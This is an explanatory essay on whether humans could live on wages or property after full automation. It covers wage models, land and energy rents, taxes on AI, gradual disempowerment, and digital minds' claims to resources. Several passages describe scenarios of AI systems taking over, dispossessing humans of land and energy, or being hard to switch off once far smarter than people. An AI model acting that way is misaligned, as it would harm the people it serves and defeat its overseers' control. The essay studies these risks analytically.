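
If labour and capital both become *N* times as large, the wage is multiplied by *N^(a−1) · N^b*, which is *N^(a+b−1)*. Since *a + b + c = 1*, this equals *N^(−c)*. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and *N* is 1,000, the wage falls by about half, and better technology would have to double productivity to offset the fall.

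The formula measures wages in output of every kind, and by that measure they fall slowly as labour and capital grow. With *c* at 0.1 and no new technology, labour and capital would have to grow by a factor of 10^20 to push wages down to a hundredth of their original level. But people need food in particular, and growing food takes land. The thousandfold expansion that halves wages also raises the rent on land about 500 times, so an hour's work rents a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling *A* wouldn't change this, because it would double wages and rents alike. To help, technology would have to produce much more food from each acre.

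Barnett describes a future of this kind, in which AIs fill so much of the solar system's usable land with computer hardware that a human can't earn enough to buy food. He doesn't expect it to happen soon, because AGI would speed up innovation, which he thinks could keep wages stable or rising for many years after companies deploy it widely. He expects this effect on wages to end because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AIs reduces wages even if capital grows as fast as the number of AIs.

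Wages could also fall sooner if AIs multiply faster than factories and railways. If *a* is 0.6 and labour grows a thousandfold while capital stays the same, wages drop to about 6% of their original level. Barnett warns that this version of the argument is potentially misleading, because AGI would help build the missing capital.

The economist Philip Trammell worked out which assumptions the argument needs in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. In his simpler models, full automation reliably lowers wages only if AI is close to a perfect substitute for human labour and something like land prevents output from growing in proportion to labour and capital. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions he had given, and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell thinks land and other natural resources have a weak effect at present, since their owners receive a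 fairly small share of output. But he limits this judgement to economies not too different from today's, and an economy that had expanded a thousandfold would be very different.

Trammell also considers the common worry that nobody will pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If output can grow in proportion to labour and capital, he says, that kilowatt-hour becomes very valuable and the owners of power plants get rich, but workers are no worse off. The teacher's wage likewise stayed at 10 designs an hour throughout, and she is worse off only because she has to buy electricity herself.

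Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds are his own judgement and don't come from the formula, which has no dates in it. They also reflect regulations that might protect human workers, customers who prefer humans, and people's reluctance to trust AI with management. Since he thinks the limits of technology are still far away, the 20-year estimate presumably depends mostly on AI growing faster than capital. That makes it more speculative than his long-run argument, because companies can eventually build more capital but not more land.

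His forecast is about wages, not that humans will starve. *What about the horses* notes that he agrees with Tabarrok that AGI won't make human labour worthless, though he thinks it may become worth less. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity. But he doesn't rule out that humans could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they might then be unable to support themselves by working.

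### Crawford's objection

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter The Roots of Progress, replied to Barnett six days later in *The future of humanity is in management* (2025). He imagines a writer in the future Barnett describes who finds that a magazine now pays $3 per thousand words. The writer thinks of driving for a living, but there are so many robotaxis that drivers earn pennies an hour.

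Crawford doesn't think this picture makes sense. He asks who the customers would be if AI did all the work and nobody got paid. He expects the economy to reach an equilibrium that keeps wages from falling so far, and governments to provide welfare on a massive scale if it doesn't. Since the purpose of technology is to produce what people need, he concludes that a model is wrong if it predicts that the most advanced technology in history will cause mass starvation.

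Korinek answers the question about customers by pointing out that the owners of AI, land and energy can buy what the economy produces, as can AI companies or the machines themselves. In his model, an economy in which machines produce only for other machines functions perfectly well, and he calls it a fallacy that humans are necessary to provide demand. A market can also be in equilibrium while people starve, as a fifth of the population does in Coles and Hammond's farming example. As for the purpose of technology, companies build what paying customers want, which leaves out people who can't earn a living. Crawford's point about governments is stronger, but a welfare programme would be a substitute for wages, and Barnett also hopes people will live on such a substitute.

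Crawford also asks why Barnett treats AI as labour when it is a kind of machine, and therefore capital. Adding capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. But wages can fall even if AI is capital. In one of Trammell's examples, which treats AI this way, output is the square root of the total work done by capital and humans. If new machines raise that total from 1 to 100, wages fall to a tenth of what they were. Earlier machines mostly raised wages because they still needed people to run them or to do the jobs around them. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, likewise argues that no economic law guarantees that technology creates jobs, and that it did so in the past because humans were the bottleneck.

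Crawford makes a better case about the transition. He expects AI to take over different jobs at very different speeds. He thinks there will be human doctors for a long time, for instance, because doctors need licences, patients want to see a human, and the work leaves little room for error. Other people would manage AI workers. A software engineer might lead a team of AIs, and many more people could start companies, because AI employees would be cheap and easy to supervise. This could keep human wages high for years, as Barnett also thinks possible, but only while humans are better than AI at managing.

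He is also right that it is somewhat odd to worry about wages at the physical limits of technology. By then, he writes, humans will have colonized the galaxy and will be able to meet all their needs instantly. But a person who can sell only her work wouldn't automatically receive a share of that wealth. Land and energy could also become scarce much earlier, if the number of AIs grew faster than technology could make those resources go further.

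Crawford and Barnett are closer on the long-run value of human work than the tone of Crawford's reply suggests. Crawford accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living and, like Barnett, doesn't rely on wages to provide one. Once AI is good enough to run companies, he expects humans to act as a board of directors for the whole economy and perhaps to live on what they own. He complained that Barnett's essay left the distinction between wages and welfare to the very end, and the essay now has a note about it near the beginning.

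Crawford's optimism assumes that AI doesn't take over the world and that AIs don't become legal persons who can negotiate their own wages. In Korinek's model, the main problem would be AIs saving their earnings and buying the land, rather than AIs earning wages. If AIs earn only their upkeep and own nothing, all the rent goes to humans.

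## The view that humans can live on what they own

People who can't live on their wages might still live off what they own, as landlords and many retired people do today. In Korinek's model, humans do well when machines earn only enough to cover their own upkeep, as long as humans own all the land. Property can support people even if nobody wants their labour, provided they own enough of it and keep it.

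### The no-trade floor

Suppose a town has enough farmland, energy and equipment to support everyone in it, and the AIs next door are better at everything. The townspeople can still live as they did before by trading only among themselves. The living standard they could reach this way, using the resources they own, is their no-trade floor. However productive AI becomes and however high it drives the price of land, the town as a whole can stay at or above this floor because it already owns the land it needs.

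Restrepo's zone without AI would be a similar refuge, except that people there might have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. People who already own these resources avoid this problem because they don't have to bid for them.

The floor applies to the town as a whole, not to each person in it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, note that in an idealized economy a country always gains by opening to trade. But the gains come from changes in prices, which can hurt many of its people. The winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nothing requires them to.

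Even the town as a whole can lose from trade if its people cannot insure themselves. Joseph Stiglitz and David Newbery showed in 1984 that free trade between two such countries can leave everyone in both worse off. When a harvest fails in a closed economy, the price of the crop rises and makes up part of the farmers' loss. Imports keep the price down, so the crop becomes riskier to grow and farmers plant less of it. The floor is therefore certain to hold only if the town can decide together to stop trading when trade goes badly.

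### Owners and non-owners

In the energy example, the price rise that starves the teacher would enrich a neighbour who owned a source of energy. The teacher owns no energy, so she has only her wage, which is 1% of subsistence when a kWh costs 100 designs. Suppose her neighbour owns a small hydroelectric plant that yields 11 kWh per working hour. The neighbour lives on 10 kWh and sells the other for 100 designs, which is ten times the teacher's hourly wage, without doing any work. Before the price rose, the spare kWh sold for only half a design.

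Someone who owns energy and also teaches can manage with slightly less than 10 kWh of her own, because her wage buys the rest.

| Price of 1 kWh | Energy that an hour's wage buys | Energy she must own per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| half a design | 20 kWh | none |
| 2 designs | 5 kWh | 5 kWh |
| 100 designs | 0.1 kWh | 9.9 kWh |
| 1,000 designs | 0.01 kWh | 9.99 kWh |

At high prices, her work makes almost no difference, and she has to own nearly everything she uses.

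Suppose a hundred people together own 1,100 kWh per working hour, and each needs 10 to live. If each of them owns 11, they all live well. If ten of them own all of it, those ten use 100 kWh and can sell the other 1,000 for 100,000 designs, while the other ninety people can buy only a tenth of a kWh each. The group owns the same amount in both cases, but in the second, ninety people die unless the owners help them.

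Without AI, the ten owners would have had little use for so much energy except to hire the other ninety. AI gives them a buyer that will pay more, so it can make the group richer overall while most of its members starve, much as Coles and Hammond's landless farmers starved even though the harvest could have fed everyone.

### Keeping it

Korinek noted that owners can lose their resources by selling them to AIs, which may be more productive and more patient. The neighbour might sell her power plant, spend the proceeds and end up in the same position as the teacher.

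To prevent this, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest limiting people's ability to sell scarce resources to AIs. If humans kept the resources they already own, they could go on using them no matter how expensive they became. The result would be a kind of human "reservation" in a world that AI dominates. Since people use up energy, they would need permanent rights to a supply of it rather than a stockpile. Alternatively, a government could pay people an income regularly adjusted to keep up with the price of land and energy.

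The adjustment matters because savings in the wrong form can lose most of their value. When energy costs half a design per kWh, savings of 10,000 designs buy 20,000 kWh, enough for 2,000 working hours, or about a year. When energy costs 100 designs per kWh, the same savings last ten hours. Someone who had instead bought a share of a power plant would have lost nothing.

### Hanson's retirement abroad

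Owners also need protection from theft. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that sharing a legal system with robots matters more than sharing values with them. When he asked his students what kind of future robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Experts at a workshop were more willing to accept impressive robots, but they mostly agreed that having the right values was very important.

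Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point, and he compared living among robots to moving abroad. Someone who has to move wants a country where she can sell her skills, buy things she likes cheaply and live without fear of robbery or murder. She doesn't look for feeble people or study surveys of citizens' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, people will have few skills to sell, so the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire in. Above all, they will need the robots to respect their property rights. Hanson expected that in such a rich world their "retirement income" would buy them a place that was "comfortable if not central".

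On this view, human property would be safest if robots relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advised humans and robots to live among each other, use the same institutions and minimize formal differences in treatment. Humans and robots would then form alliances with each other, and fewer disputes would set all humans against all robots.

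The later post also separates the fear that richer neighbours will rob people from the fear that they will outbid them. Hanson thought modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, since interest rates had long been high and wages were far above subsistence. He added that differences in values can reduce competition. If humans want homes with sea views and robots prefer mountains, rich robots won't push up the price of the coast. But different values don't reduce competition for energy, which both need.

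*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that law matters more when each side only wants good things for itself. But it points out that an AI that wanted humans to get what they want would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Such an AI might feed the teacher, who has no property for the law to protect.

Owners also depend on the law staying favourable to them. Hanson acknowledged that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the laws under which the natives prosper. AIs with votes, or governments that listened mainly to AI companies, could legally dispossess people through taxes. A 10% tax on the value of energy would take 1.1 of the neighbour's 11 kWh, leaving her 9.9, which is just enough if she also takes up teaching. At any higher rate she couldn't survive unless the government gave some of the money back.

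### Taxing what becomes scarce

If the government does give the money back, the same tax can save people who own nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz argue this with a model in which machines and humans do interchangeable work using some other input, such as capital or land. Adding a machine lowers the wage slightly, and the owners of the other input gain exactly what the existing workers lose. For example, if the wage falls by one cent an hour and the economy uses a billion hours of labour, $10 million moves from workers to owners.

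Wages can recover if the other input is capital, because investors build more of it. If it is land, wages eventually fall, as in Barnett's argument, and landowners get the gains. Workers can end up worse off even if their wages hold up, because they need somewhere to live. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's examples, rich owners take the homes near a city's centre, so workers have to move to the edge and commute longer.

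Land is also unusually easy to tax without doing harm. A tax on wages discourages work and a tax on factories discourages building them, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a tax on such resources could compensate everyone who loses from AI and still leave the owners better off than before.

In the group where ten people own all the energy, a tax that took 900 of the 1,100 kWh would keep the other ninety alive. Each owner would have 20 kWh left, twice what she needs. The tax would have to fall on something fixed, such as the river or the sunny land, because investors wouldn't build dams or solar panels if they expected to lose four fifths of the output.

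Korinek and Stiglitz regard such payments as a substitute for missing insurance rather than as charity. If people could have bought insurance against AI before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners would now owe money to the losers. Nobody sold this insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet.

### Newer proposals

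Rich countries now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which won't work if wages become a small part of the economy. If labour earned 5% of all income, even a 100% tax on wages would raise no more than 5% of that income. Korinek and Lockwood compare the alternatives in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026).

| What the government taxes | Who pays first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Land, radio spectrum and other fixed resources | Their owners | It is hard to separate the resource from what owners have built on it |
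| AI services sold to consumers | The consumers | It misses whatever AI uses for its own purposes |
| Compute or robots | Owners of the hardware | It discourages investment |
| Monopoly profits of AI companies | Their shareholders | It is hard to distinguish these profits from a fair reward for taking risks |
| Capital that an AGI owns | The AGI | It slows the growth of that capital |

While humans are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption. These taxes reach people who live on wealth as well as people who work, and they don't discourage saving. To raise all its current revenue this way, the United States would need a rate of about 37.5%. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would fit this approach if only consumers paid it. If businesses paid it too, it would discourage them from using AI in production.

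Korinek and Lockwood would mostly delay taxes on compute, because they make companies build less AI infrastructure. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the case for taxing compute rests on overconfident predictions about how technology will develop over decades. It accepts, however, that the tax system may eventually need to change.

But making AI more expensive to run could be useful if AI competes with people for energy. In the energy example, a tax of 99 designs on each AI-hour would leave AI owners able to pay at most 1 design for a kWh. The teacher's wage of 10 designs would then be just enough to live on, and the government would have 99 designs from every AI-hour to spend. If the supply of energy were fixed, just as many AIs would run as before, and the owners of the energy would bear the cost. If the supply weren't fixed, some power stations would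 no longer be worth building. The tax would work like Smith's limit on data centres, except that it would also raise money.

In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, AGI owns the capital and spends much of what it produces on its own goals, so a tax on human consumption would miss most of the economy. They compare taxing the AGI's capital to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now gives people more to live on this year but leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. If the capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, the tax slows its growth to about 15%, and human income grows at the same rate. A different assumption about how much people value extra income raises the best tax rate to about 11%. At either rate, the government has to be able to make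 the AGI pay.

### Money or ownership

Governments could also give people a share of the capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give people. A basic income gives the least, since people receive money but can influence the companies that produce it only by voting for politicians. They may also have to share the money with copied minds. A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares, gives more control, because the state can vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays cash to residents, while Norway's pays for public services.

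Universal basic capital goes further by giving the shares to individuals. The government might restrict their right to sell, for the same reason that Korinek and Stiglitz would restrict sales of land. Trammell and Ho ask why people shouldn't receive cash instead and buy shares if they want them. One answer is that many would save too little, because they are used to being able to fall back on work. Another is that a person's shares benefit others too, because widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very rich people with too much power.

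Ownership also works as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood point out that shares in AI companies will earn little if AI stalls and a great deal if it replaces workers, which is when people will need the money. But shareholders may still be unable to afford food if most of the gains go to landowners, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, because food prices could rise faster than dividends. A tax on land or a share in its rent would protect people better against that.

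### Would property outlast human work?

These proposals depend on a state that wants to protect people's income and property. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and markets have served people partly because both needed them. Workers receive about 60% of American output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

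If AI replaces people in all these roles, the state would lose little by neglecting them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any AI seizing power, because companies and countries that insist on human workers and decisions would lose out to those that don't. At first, humans might be rich but have less and less influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, humans could no longer meet their basic needs. Humans could still live on what they own under relative disempowerment, so the question is whether disempowerment would stop there.

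Redistribution might make people more vulnerable. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. If it is funded by taxes on AI and pays its citizens an income, they depend on it instead. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard taxes on AI, and limits on what AI can own, mostly as stopgaps. Companies would try to avoid these measures, and countries that gave up growth to protect their people might fall behind others.

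Their evidence includes rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for subsidies, public jobs and free healthcare. These two monarchies are better evidence that people can still receive an income after losing political power, or without ever having it. Venezuela shows that this income can also collapse.

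*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment don't develop the social side of their argument far enough. This criticism seems fair about property. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a state might care less about its citizens, but caring less doesn't give it a reason to take what they own. The stronger reason to take it is that AI could make the land and energy humans own much more valuable to somebody else.

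Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people whose work isn't considered valuable, especially the elderly and disabled. No law of nature prevents this from continuing. But pensioners today can vote, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has had to decide whether to support a population in which nobody's work is worth anything.

A closer historical parallel is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Kulveit and colleagues cite this as evidence that owning capital doesn't preserve power. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* answers that many individual aristocrats still prospered, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Both claims can be true. The example is encouraging only for humans who own land, though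 the aristocrats also had seats in Parliament while their influence was declining.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks that AIs would have their own reasons to respect human property if they owned property too. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he says the other 49 American states could change the Constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. He thinks they don't because everyone else would fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, he says, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

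The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the Bolsheviks' victims and the Alaskans do useful work, while humans in this future would not, so AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that today's best AIs will eventually become obsolete too, so an AI with savings wouldn't want a rule that lets others seize the property of the useless. Filan suggested that engineers could keep upgrading old AIs, which would be harder to do with human brains.

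Assadi's argument is strongest if there are many AIs with separate property and none of them can be sure of staying useful. It is weaker if AIs can deny property rights only to humans. European settlers in North America and Australia took land from Indigenous people while respecting one another's titles, and the settlers' property markets didn't collapse.

Trammell and Ho consider one way for people to defend their property without relying on anyone's goodwill. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that could shut it down or even destroy it. People could then withhold their capital as striking workers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho offer this as an extreme case and warn that it could be very dangerous if done badly. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that humans might enforce their claims over AIs by threatening to turn off the computers, since the people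 who set property rules haven't always been the most intelligent. But they doubt this would work against an AI far more intelligent than humans, just as a two-year-old can't enforce property rights against adults.

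## The view that digital minds have claims to resources too

Taxes on AI capital and limits on selling land to AIs both aim to protect what humans own. But if some AIs are digital minds whose interests matter morally, they may also have a fair claim to the energy and land that humans depend on. Shulman and Bostrom ask how strong that claim could become in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They warn that humans could either mistreat an enormous number of beings that matter, or treat those beings fairly by today's rules and leave too little for themselves.

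### Getting more from the same resources

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more happiness from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monsters. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers may one day be able to build such beings. They use the politer name "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being.

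The simplest way for a digital mind to gain more well-being than a human from the same resources is to need less to stay alive. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. If energy were scarce and a month of either life mattered equally, there would be a strong case for giving the energy to the digital minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper gives little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to run, beyond a remark that hardware costs will probably fall.

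Because electronic signals travel much faster than signals between neurons, a digital mind might also experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. Running twice as fast takes close to twice as much hardware, at least at first, so speed doesn't reduce the resources each experienced year requires. But it lets a single mind use far more resources well. A digital mind with a thousand times the resources it needs to subsist could use them to experience a thousand times as much life, which a human could not do.

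Engineers could also give digital minds preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy. If a mind's life goes well when it gets what it wants, a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist would live well. Some philosophers wouldn't count such an odd wish towards anyone's well-being, but digital minds could also want friendship and knowledge, which virtual reality might provide with few resources. Minds this easy to satisfy would compete little with humans for resources unless people felt obliged to keep creating more of them.

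Shulman and Bostrom also list fast copying as a route to super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections* replies that this confuses one efficient mind with many ordinary ones. A million digital minds may have more total well-being than one human without getting more of it from each unit of energy. The criticism is correct, and *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, treats a population explosion separately from minds that can individually have better lives than humans. But large numbers of digital minds are enough to cause trouble for welfare payments and elections, even if none of them is a super-beneficiary.

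Experts seem to think that digital minds are more likely to be very numerous than to have extraordinary individual capacities for welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. One question asked what share of digital welfare would come from minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for it, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that the comparison with humans made sense. Yet the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital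 minds important. The question about capacity also leaves out minds that are super-beneficiaries only because they cost little to run.

### A basic income shared with copies

Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might have at least as good a claim to a universal basic income as humans do. Suppose a government has 480,000 units of energy to give away each month and divides them equally among 1,000 humans and 1,000 digital minds. A human needs 120 units a month and a digital mind needs 1, which is the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. The number of digital minds then doubles every month.

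| Months passed | Digital minds | Equal monthly payment | Human share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 240 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 160 | 33% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 96 | 20% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 512,000 | 0.9 | 0.2% |

Humans start with twice what they need, but after two months the payment is too small to keep them alive. After nine months it is also too small to keep the digital minds running. A budget ten times as large would delay the human shortfall by only four months. The new minds might also work and pay tax, but if competition pushes their wages down to the cost of their upkeep, there will be nothing left to tax.

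The government could instead pay each recipient according to need. *Questions about and Objections* argues that this wouldn't be unfair discrimination, because many countries already pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive. In the example, paying each human 120 units and each digital mind 1 would require 376,000 units in the eighth month, so everyone could live. But it would require 632,000 in the ninth, which is more than the budget. The government would then have to choose whom to support, and the energy that keeps one human alive would keep 120 digital minds running. Unequal payments therefore delay the shortage, but the government would still need to limit copying.

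Giving digital minds equal votes would make matters worse for humans, who by the eighth month would cast about one vote in 250. The digital majority could then set the payments and rewrite the property laws.

Whether the number of digital minds would grow like this depends partly on why people make them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though he thinks the true figure could differ by several orders of magnitude. He counts AI systems with outward signs of a mind, such as lasting goals and a stable personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. He expects most of them to be used in roles such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, and their number to be limited more by demand than by computing power.

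If there were as many digital minds as humans, an equal basic income would be half as large as one for humans alone, which a rich society could probably afford. But in the table's first month, a copy uses 1 unit of energy to run and receives 240 in basic income, so anyone who could keep that payment would have a reason to make copies that nobody wanted for company or work.

### Would humans owe them anything?

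A digital mind with no interests has no claim to a basic income. Some researchers doubt that AI systems could have feelings, at least on present designs. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues that consciousness depends on what biological mechanisms do, so running the right computation isn't enough (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, *Artificial Persons*, 2026). Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were less doubtful, with median estimates of a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050.

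Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have claims of justice even if it felt nothing. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a person in politics if they had the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and want to keep to them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why either capacity requires feelings. They don't think any current AI has both, and they expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately. But on their view, an AI that had both would be entitled to make claims on the state, as human citizens are. Rawls wrote about humans, so this extends his theory well beyond its original use, and anyone who thinks a being matters only if it has feelings will probably reject it.

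This view also limits the claims of super-beneficiaries. For Rawls, a just society distributes things like income and opportunity, which are useful for almost any plan of life, and a citizen doesn't get more of them because she enjoys them more intensely. A mind that got a thousand times as much joy from a kilowatt-hour would have no extra claim to it. But this doesn't limit the total claims of copies, because each copy that counts as a person has a claim of its own.

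Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore oppose giving artificial persons the same set of rights as humans. Rawls assumed that citizens have roughly equal powers and need each other's cooperation because resources are moderately scarce. An AI that can copy itself and live indefinitely might not need human cooperation, even though it draws on some of the same energy humans use. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons could live under separate constitutions, somewhat as nations do, but they don't work out how the two groups would divide resources.

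A strict utilitarian would give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if humanity died out as a result. Other moral theories generally treat giving away all your possessions as generous but optional, and taking other people's possessions as wrong. But a government still has to decide who gets public money and who can vote, so Shulman and Bostrom think these theories face a milder version of the problem.

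Perhaps it is permissible for humans to favour their own kind. States already spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to excuse the oppression of other humans and the abuse of animals. They add that favouring one's own community wouldn't necessarily exclude digital minds. Someone might have closer ties to an AI she works with every day than to a human on the other side of the world.

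Humans could also avoid the problem by not creating digital minds with strong claims. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a similar argument in 2010 about "posthumans" who might have greater moral status than people do today. It fits the view that morality is about making existing people happy rather than adding happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The argument also applies only before the minds exist. Once they exist, refusing to recognize them in law would leave their moral claims unchanged. About a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar.

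Digital minds might need property more than welfare payments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests there is a case for letting "digital people" own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. These rights wouldn't use up a welfare budget, since they mainly require others not to interfere. But they would let digital people buy the land whose rent supports humans in Korinek's model. The paper also cautions that some rights would make it easier for AIs to take over, suddenly or gradually.

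### Leaving humans a ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian who cares only about total well-being, the last division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because an economy with digital minds could be so much larger than today's.

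They recommend agreeing on this in advance. Suppose that otherwise a coin toss would decide which side gets everything. Humans and the utilitarian would then each expect about half of what they could hope for. The compromise gives humans 90% and the utilitarian nearly 100%, so both should prefer it. It is also a sensible hedge for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

Under the compromise, humans would have as much as they have today once the economy had grown 10,000-fold. That would take about 50 years at 20% annual growth, but more than 300 years at 3%. If the compromise began before then, humans' share would need to start much higher and shrink as the economy grew, to avoid a large cut in their living standards.

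Growth would also have to include the things people need to survive. In the earlier energy example, a hundred people need 1,000 kWh per working hour. A 0.01% share would cover this only if the whole economy had 10 million kWh per working hour. More software or films wouldn't help them if the energy supply stayed the same and digital minds could use the rest.

The 90% figure is less secure than the 99.99%. *Questions about and Objections* notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they got it, and suggests that they may assume extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich. That is true of most things people buy now, but Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that future technology might give humans new and expensive ways to live much better. A human who could buy a thousand more years of life might mind losing 99.99% of the world's resources much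 more.

### Rules for copies

Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans in the same position. They imagine that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely limit its use, since otherwise a few parents could have enough children to bankrupt the welfare system. Governments might issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child in advance. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be fair to humans, similar rules could be fair to digital minds.

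They suggest handling votes similarly, by making anyone who copies themselves share their voting power with the copies. In the table, humans would keep half the votes, however many copies the digital minds made. Under the same rule for the basic income, each human would get 240 units a month, and each original digital mind would share 240 with its copies. After eight doublings, 256 minds would be living on each of those shares, slightly more than a share could support. The copies would suffer for a decision they didn't make, which is a good reason to require the money before anyone creates a copy.

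Companies will probably decide how many copies to make, at least at first, so the deposit should come from them. The rules may also need to protect minds from their makers. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to delete older minds when newer ones can earn more on the same hardware. The older minds might then have a strong claim to the resources they need to keep running. If a mind wants to stop for good, someone could still reload it from a saved copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently.

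All these rules require someone to count minds, which may be difficult. Shiller gives the example of a single model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts a hundred minds, since that is how they appear to users. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that an AI might copy itself and later merge the copies. Paying or limiting each mind separately would encourage owners to present their systems as many minds or as one, whichever was more profitable. It might be easier to limit the energy or hardware each owner can use.

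Shulman and Bostrom also want any arrangement to respect two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that work in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or chips and whether they came from a womb or a factory. A government could still treat minds differently if their needs or abilities to reproduce differ, but it couldn't favour a human over an otherwise identical emulation just because the human is biological. *Questions about and Objections* points out that someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept both principles and still give digital minds nothing.

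### Designing minds to agree

Humans would be a tiny minority in this future, so they would need the digital majority to keep supporting their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority would want to uphold the arrangement and would design later generations to want the same. They compare the arrangement to the support that societies already give minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly and the British royal family.

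One objection is that consent means little if one side designed the other to give it. Many people would be uneasy about parents who used genetic engineering to make a child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some goals, so they may as well choose ones with good results. They add that an engineered child might struggle with desires that conflict with the engineered one, whereas designers might be able to give a digital mind a mild respect for human property that doesn't interfere with the rest of its life.

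In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen argues that it can be permissible to design intelligent robots that want to serve humans. He compares them to people who are content to wash dishes for a living.

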